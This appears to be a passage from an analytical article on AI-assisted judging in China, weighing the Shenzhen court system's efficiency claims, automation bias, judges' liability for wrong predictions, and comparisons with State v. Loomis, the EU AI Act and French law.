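The advice moved judges about six percentage points towards the formula in both places, although they started from very different positions. Most decisions stayed the same. A harsh formula will therefore tend to make judges somewhat harsher, and a lenient one somewhat more lenient, whether or not its advice is good. This matters for models that reproduce past sentences or rarely predict innocence, because even a small influence would apply to every case in a court system.

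The effect also differed between defendants. In Wisconsin, Imai and colleagues found tentative signs that the score made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men rated as risky. This widened an existing gap between the sexes, although the score doesn't use gender. The score had little effect on racial differences.

Chinese judges might respond more strongly than these American judges did, because a judge who ignores a deviation warning has to answer to the court's leadership, while the bail judges could ignore the score without explanation. Sprick adds that judges may find it comforting when a machine appears to share responsibility for a difficult decision, particularly in politically sensitive cases. But bail is a quick decision based on little information, and a judge who has heard a whole trial may rely less on a number. Researchers could test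 this with an experiment in which Chinese judges decide on guilt or a sentence with and without a model's prediction, and the courts already have the software to run one.

### What the courts gain

The case for the Shenzhen system starts with judges' workload. According to the white paper, judges there closed 773,828 cases in 2025, an average of 744 each, up 249 from the year before. Zheng (2026), in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*, adds that 744 was 261 above the average for Guangdong province. The white paper also reports that the share of cases appealed fell by 48%, that the share higher courts changed or sent back fell by 65%, and that reading a file can take tens of minutes instead of a day.

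The size of the gain is uncertain. In other figures from the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025), the workload around the time of the launch was over 700,000 cases a year and nearly 600 per judge. The 2025 total is only about a tenth higher, and the 2025 number per judge about a quarter higher. The two sets of figures may count different things, such as cases on the docket and cases closed. The white paper also credits other reforms, including better case management and more specialised judges. No comparable group of courts went without the system, so nobody can separate its effect from that of the other reforms.

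Fewer appeals could mean that judgments are better, that losing parties find fluent reasons more persuasive, or that they see less point in appealing. Luo argues that appeals are losing their meaning because decisions already carry "the weight of algorithmic legitimacy". Another explanation for the fall in reversals is that the intermediate court uses the same system as the city's district courts, whose decisions it reviews on appeal. Judges who read similar summaries of the same file are more likely to agree, even when they are wrong.

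An average of 744 cases a year is about three per working day. Many are simple, but the safeguard in the three-step pattern is the judge's revision of the draft, and judges have less time for it as the number of cases rises.

A trial in Pakistan gives a more reliable estimate of how much an LLM can help judges. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 trial judges in 118 courts into three groups to test JudgeGPT, an assistant they built to search Pakistani statutes and rulings. One group got JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, another got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the general course. A district with the median share of judges in the first group closed about 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly, and the quality of the writing improved slightly.

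This gain is far below the 50% reported from Shenzhen, though only some judges in each district had the assistant, and the Shenzhen system covers many more tasks. In the Pakistani trial, judges who were trained to use the tool used it about four times as much as those who had only the general course. They shifted towards summarising and improving text, and away from asking open legal questions and having the LLM write whole passages. Shenzhen's core function, drafting the reasons, is closer to the use that the training discouraged. Appeal rates and writing quality don't show whether the judges reached the right verdicts.

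Liu Zhuang thinks the spread of such systems carries small risks and large benefits. His strongest argument is that judges in China and elsewhere already use commercial chatbots privately, and these can invent law and leak confidential material. A court's own system runs on a closed network, retrieves the text of the law from an official database and records what the judge and the machine did. Chinese judgments rest on statutes and don't need to cite earlier cases, so there is also less for an LLM to invent. This is a good argument for using a court's own system instead of a public chatbot, but the echo of bias could arise with either.

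Many judges resisted the Shenzhen system at first, but most changed their minds after trying it, Liu told Yicai. A senior judge who handles complicated company cases valued its memory, because even careful notes can miss a detail. Judges who decide small-loan disputes had little use for it, since those cases need hardly any reasoning. Some colleagues found it weak on the most complex cases. A vice-president of one court feared it would widen the gap between judges who are good with AI and those who aren't.

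The national rollout will bring in courts with lighter workloads and fewer electronic files, particularly in central and western China. Liu doubts that all of them need the system enough to justify the computing costs.

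## Who is responsible for a wrong prediction

As more courts adopt these systems, some judges will sign judgments that rest on a wrong prediction. Suppose this happens in the case of Sun and Ma's fight over a parking space. The file contains a neighbour's statement that Ma grabbed Sun's collar and swung first. The court's program matches the case to thousands of injury convictions and outputs a suggested sentence of eight months in prison, with no mention of self-defence. The judge has two more cases to finish that day, overlooks the neighbour's statement and convicts Sun.

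### The people who made the data and the program

If the program was trained on CAIL2018, it had almost no acquittals to learn from and no label for Article 20, the rule on justifiable defence. Sun's lawyer could find this out quickly, because Xiao and colleagues describe in their paper how they filtered the articles. But this would not help Sun much, because the organisers released the data for research and no published source shows that a court tool uses it. COHUBICOL lists the dataset as no longer actively maintained, so a complaint about it would probably go unanswered.

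The program's developer has more useful records, such as the training data, the test results and perhaps a figure for how often the program misses a valid defence. Sun can't see any of them unless the developer or the court publishes them.

Sun could try to sue. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published 24 articles on lawsuits about AI, *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026). They cover disputes over things like deepfakes, price discrimination by algorithm and self-driving cars, although the headline of Yicai Global's *China's Supreme People's Court Issues First Rules for AI Adjudication* (2026) could suggest rules for AI that decides cases. According to the court newspaper's summary, people harmed by someone's use of AI generally have to show that the other side was at fault, unless a statute sets a stricter rule. Those who release free open-source code and explain its risks may escape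 liability, but this exemption is in the part on intellectual property and may not apply to a claim like Sun's.

Sun's bigger problem would be proving that the prediction caused the harm, because the developer would reply that the program only made a suggestion, which the judge was free to reject.

### The court's rules on AI

The Supreme People's Court set out its position on AI in judges' work on 9 December 2022 in *关于规范和加强人工智能司法应用的意见*. Article 5 bars AI from deciding cases in place of a judge, however advanced the technology becomes. AI output is only a reference, and users can refuse a tool or stop using it at any time. Article 4 requires courts to prevent flaws in data or models from making trials unfair. Under Article 6, the responsible authorities must be able to inspect how a system reaches its results, and users must get a clear explanation of what it can and can't do.

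No article requires a court to tell defendants that it used AI or to show them the output. Article 10 also weakens the right to refuse a tool, because it supports warnings about judgments that deviate from similar cases. Luo found that judges who ignore such a warning have to justify themselves to the court's leadership.

The court has stricter rules about advice from people. Under its 2015 opinions on judicial responsibility, *关于完善人民法院司法责任制的若干意见*, a panel can take a hard legal question to a meeting of specialist judges, and the record of the discussion goes into the case file. Court presidents who intervene in a sensitive case must also leave a record in the file. The 2022 opinions require AI results to be "traceable", but they don't require the program's suggestion to go into the file. Even if they did, Sun's lawyer might never see it, since Chinese courts keep records of internal discussions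 in a separate volume normally closed to the parties.

The most detailed safeguards are in *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (2026), a guide to AI agents from the Shenzhen court and its university partners. It warns that judges who delegate too much could leave their core powers "hollowed out". It requires a person to confirm every key decision and the system to log every operation. It also bans "judgment suggestions" and "one-click conclusions", and tells developers to block requests for them. Applied strictly, the ban would rule out the program in Sun's case and most other tools that propose a sentence. Most Chinese courts reportedly have such a tool. But the guide is advisory, and it doesn't mention giving the parties access to the logs.

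According to the University of Oxford's survey of AI in criminal justice, China has no dedicated legislation on AI in criminal proceedings and doesn't require training in its use. However, lawyers sometimes have to disclose their use of AI to the court. The Xiamen Maritime Court ordered this in a civil case in 2025 and then issued guidelines for litigants.

### Responsible for life

The 2015 opinions make judges responsible for the quality of their cases for life. The opinions originally applied only to pilot courts, but China Daily's *Key changes to China's judicial system since 2012* (2017) reports that the courts extended the reform nationwide after July 2016. In December 2018 the Supreme People's Court sent all provincial high courts a further notice to implement it fully.

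Judges bear lifelong responsibility for their cases, but they face sanctions only if they deliberately break the law, or if their gross negligence causes a wrong judgment with serious consequences. The opinions also list reasons for a reversal on retrial that don't count against the judge, including new evidence, a change in the law, and a dispute over facts or law on which the judge can reasonably explain the decision. *法官责任的层次及展开*, an article in Global Law Review, similarly distinguishes between the duty judges always have and the consequences they face only if they breach it.

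What happens to Sun's judge therefore depends on why the conviction was wrong:

- If the judge never read the neighbour's statement, this could be gross negligence.
- If the judge read it but believed Ma, and can explain why, there is no liability, even if the program's suggestion made Ma's account seem more convincing.
- If the neighbour came forward only after the trial, the exemption for new evidence applies.

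The second situation is probably the most common way for a prediction to do harm, and it is the one in which nobody is liable. It would also be hard to accuse a judge of gross negligence for following a widely used program. If a judge wrongly rejected its suggestion, the record would show that the judge had been warned in writing.

The rules also cover help from people. If a judge's assistant had left the neighbour's statement out of a summary, the assistant would share responsibility with the judge, who should have checked the summary. A program can't be held responsible, so the judge's share grows as software takes over the assistants' work.

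Sun can file a complaint, which the court must check, but can't start disciplinary proceedings. The court's supervision department investigates, and a provincial disciplinary committee then considers the case. Penalties range from delayed promotion to dismissal, and the case can lead to a criminal investigation. The law professor Zhou Changjun (2016) criticised the opinions soon after their release because the standard for holding judges accountable was unclear, and called for a separate statute on disciplining judges.

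Recent official statements have repeated the principle without changing these details. The Supreme People's Court's draft work report of March 2026 has one sentence on AI systems that assist with trials, which calls for developing them "steadily and prudently", keeping them in an assisting role and holding only judges responsible. According to the AI-written digest published with Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026), the lawyer Li Bin wants judges to read the case details themselves instead of relying on AI summaries, and asks for detailed rules on AI use. At a national conference on 16 November 2026, the court added that court and division presidents must also take responsibility for supervision (Guangming Online, 2026).

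The Supreme People's Court is drafting opinions on AI-assisted trials that will set more detailed rules. *法官主导、技术辅助、提质增效* (2026) describes two consultation meetings the court held. Participants agreed that judges must lead and that courts must never pursue efficiency at the expense of quality. Some suggested ethics tests before a system goes live, monitoring while it runs, and a separate chapter listing prohibited uses. The court's account doesn't mention any proposal to let defendants know about or challenge the use of AI.

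### Appeal, retrial and compensation

Sun's best remedy is an ordinary appeal. He doesn't need to know about the program to appeal, because the higher court reviews the facts and the law afresh, and his lawyer can point to the neighbour's statement. The appeal is a weaker check if the higher court's program also misses the statement.

If the appeal fails, Sun can petition for a retrial. Courts handled about 26,000 criminal petition cases in 2025, while retrials cleared 39 people of wrongful convictions, according to notes attached to the work report. Such corrections are clearly rare, though the two figures don't give a success rate, because many petitions concern the sentence and cases can take more than a year. The Supreme People's Court presents the fall in these corrections since 2021 as evidence that trials have improved, but the number would also fall if courts became less willing to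 reopen cases.

China's State Compensation Law entitles Sun to a payment for each day he spent in prison, but only if a retrial clears him. He doesn't have to show that anyone was at fault, so it doesn't matter whether the error came from the data, the program or the judge. The state can recover the money from the judge only for serious misconduct, such as bribery or deliberately bending the law. In 2025 the courts closed 6,865 compensation cases arising from investigations, prosecutions, trials and similar matters.

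### What Eric Loomis could and couldn't see

A defendant who knows about a program may still be unable to challenge it. In 2013 a Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after he pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend, and it rated Loomis as high risk. The company behind COMPAS treated how it calculated the scores as a trade secret, and Loomis argued that he could not check whether they were accurate.

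The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the appeal in *State v. Loomis* (2016), reasoning that Loomis could check the inputs because they came from his own answers and his public criminal record. But it ruled that judges may not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must explain which other factors support the sentence. Reports that contain the scores must warn judges that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have raised questions about whether the program overstates the risk posed by minority offenders. The United States Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

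The trial judge said the sentence would have been the same without the scores. Nobody can verify this, and the judge may believe it even if it is wrong. In the Wisconsin bail trial, seeing a score moved some of the judge's decisions towards it, but a judge can't tell which ones.

Still, Loomis was better off than Sun, because he knew the program existed, saw his scores and could check the facts behind them. Sun doesn't know that the program missed the neighbour's statement.

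### The European Union and France

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) classes AI as high-risk if a judicial authority uses it to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a specific case. A program that suggests a charge or a sentence to a judge closely fits this description. The category excludes purely administrative help, such as anonymising judgments.

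Other exemptions include one for narrow procedural tasks and one for systems that detect departures from earlier decision patterns, as long as these systems aren't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review. A deviation warning shown after the judgment, for an audit, could qualify, but one that makes judges rethink their drafts would have a weaker claim. None of these exemptions applies to a system that profiles people, meaning it uses their personal data to evaluate or predict things about them.

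The differences from the Chinese opinions are clearest in what each would mean for Sun:

| | China's 2022 opinions | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Policy document for the courts | Binding law with penalties |
| Human control | The judge decides, and AI output is a reference | People must be able to understand, override and stop the system |
| Training data | Flaws must not make trials unfair | Developers must check for bias and use representative data |
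| Records | Results must be traceable | The system logs its operation, and the court keeps the logs for at least six months |
| Telling the defendant | No rule | The court must tell defendants that it uses the system |
| Explanation | For the responsible authorities | Defendants can ask what role the system played in the decision |

The European rules have gaps too. Logs need only be kept for six months, but a retrial may begin years later. Each member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined. The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as those in courts. A European defendant therefore can't yet rely on most of these rules.

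A French law of March 2019 also forbids reusing the identities of judges and court clerks in published judgments to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. Offenders face up to five years in prison. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, upheld the ban because profiling judges this way could put pressure on them or encourage parties to pick a favourable court.

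The French ban would not outlaw a model trained on CAIL2018, whose records don't name the judges. Researchers can also work around the ban by replacing judges' names with pseudonyms, as *The Judge Variable* did to study how individual French judges decide custody disputes. But the ban makes it harder for a defence lawyer to show that a particular judge rarely accepts self-defence claims. In China, court leaders can compare judges through deviation warnings, while outsiders must rely on incomplete public records.

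### Whether a signature is enough

Supporters of the Chinese approach argue that responsibility should rest with a single identifiable person. Unlike a program, a judge can give reasons, face discipline and be overturned on appeal. If responsibility were divided among the judge, the court and a software company, each could blame the others. Naming one responsible person may also matter for public confidence. Yicai cites a survey in which fewer than a fifth of Chinese internet users were willing to trust LLMs in the justice system.

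Critics reply that a signature shows who is responsible for a judgment, but not whether that person checked it. Law professor Ma Changshan accepts that AI can make courts more efficient, but argues in *司法人工智能的重塑效应及其限度* that algorithmic decisions need their own rules and remedies, and that AI struggles to deliver substantive justice in difficult cases. Shuai Yinan (2020) similarly argues that such systems may fail to recognise what matters in new, complex and high-profile cases, and calls for limits on their use.

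The critics have the better argument about errors like the one in Sun's case. Naming the judge gives the judge a reason to be careful, but a judge with hundreds of cases a year may not have time to be. It also doesn't help Sun challenge the error. Liu Zhuang suggests publishing all judgments so that the public can supervise the courts. This would help researchers find unusual verdicts, but a judgment that omits the neighbour's statement would look normal.

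A court could keep the judge fully responsible and still make it easier to check how the prediction affected the decision. It could record the judge's provisional decision before showing the prediction, put both in the part of the file that the defence can read, and tell defendants that they can ask to see them. An appeal court would then know whether the judge changed the decision after seeing the prediction. Judges might object that this exposes their private deliberations, or they might record a provisional decision only as a formality. Disclosing only the prediction would protect the judge's deliberations, but the appeal court would no longer know whether the judge had changed the decision.

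### Whether researchers should build these models

Computer scientists have also argued about their own responsibility. The debate began with a 2019 paper that introduced DGN, the network for predicting prison terms that Wang and colleagues later tested on CAIL cases. In *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death*, Leins, Lau and Baldwin (2020) asked whether the conference should have published it, who should decide and on what basis. They emphasised the risk that others will misuse a method and the need for data statements, which document where a dataset comes from and whom it represents. CAIL2018's documentation would fall short as a data statement, since its organisers give no dates, no account of quality checks and no reason for including defendants' names.

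Tsarapatsanis and Aletras (2021) examined the same dispute in *On the Ethical Limits of Natural Language Processing on Legal Text* and put more weight on academic freedom. They noted that legal and ethical norms differ widely between countries and warned against moralism in research on law.

The strongest argument for open study is that it has exposed flaws in these models. Because researchers could download CAIL2018 and run tests on it, they found that models predict convictions for people whose described conduct is no crime, and that BERT responds to the mention of a knife but not of a baton. Nobody outside the courts can run such tests on Faxin or the Shenzhen system. A ban on publishing this research would leave the courts' own tools in place and remove the best evidence about how such tools fail.

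Researchers who use the dataset often limit their claims. Several organisers of the 2018 challenge wrote in *How Does NLP Benefit Legal System* (Zhong, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) that legal AI should help professionals rather than replace them, and that its results should serve only as a reference. This is a clear retreat from the "machine judge" they had described in 2018. Wang and colleagues present the missing-evidence test in PROSE as only one measurable part of the principle that doubt should benefit the accused.

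Such statements don't bind anyone who downloads a model or the data. A licence could prohibit use in real criminal cases, but the copy of CAIL2018 on Hugging Face lists its licence as "unknown". The EU law exempts systems built solely for scientific research, and its duties apply once someone supplies such a system to a court. That division suits this field because a flawed model in a published paper gives other researchers something to test, while the same model used by a judge could wrongly keep Sun in prison for eight months.
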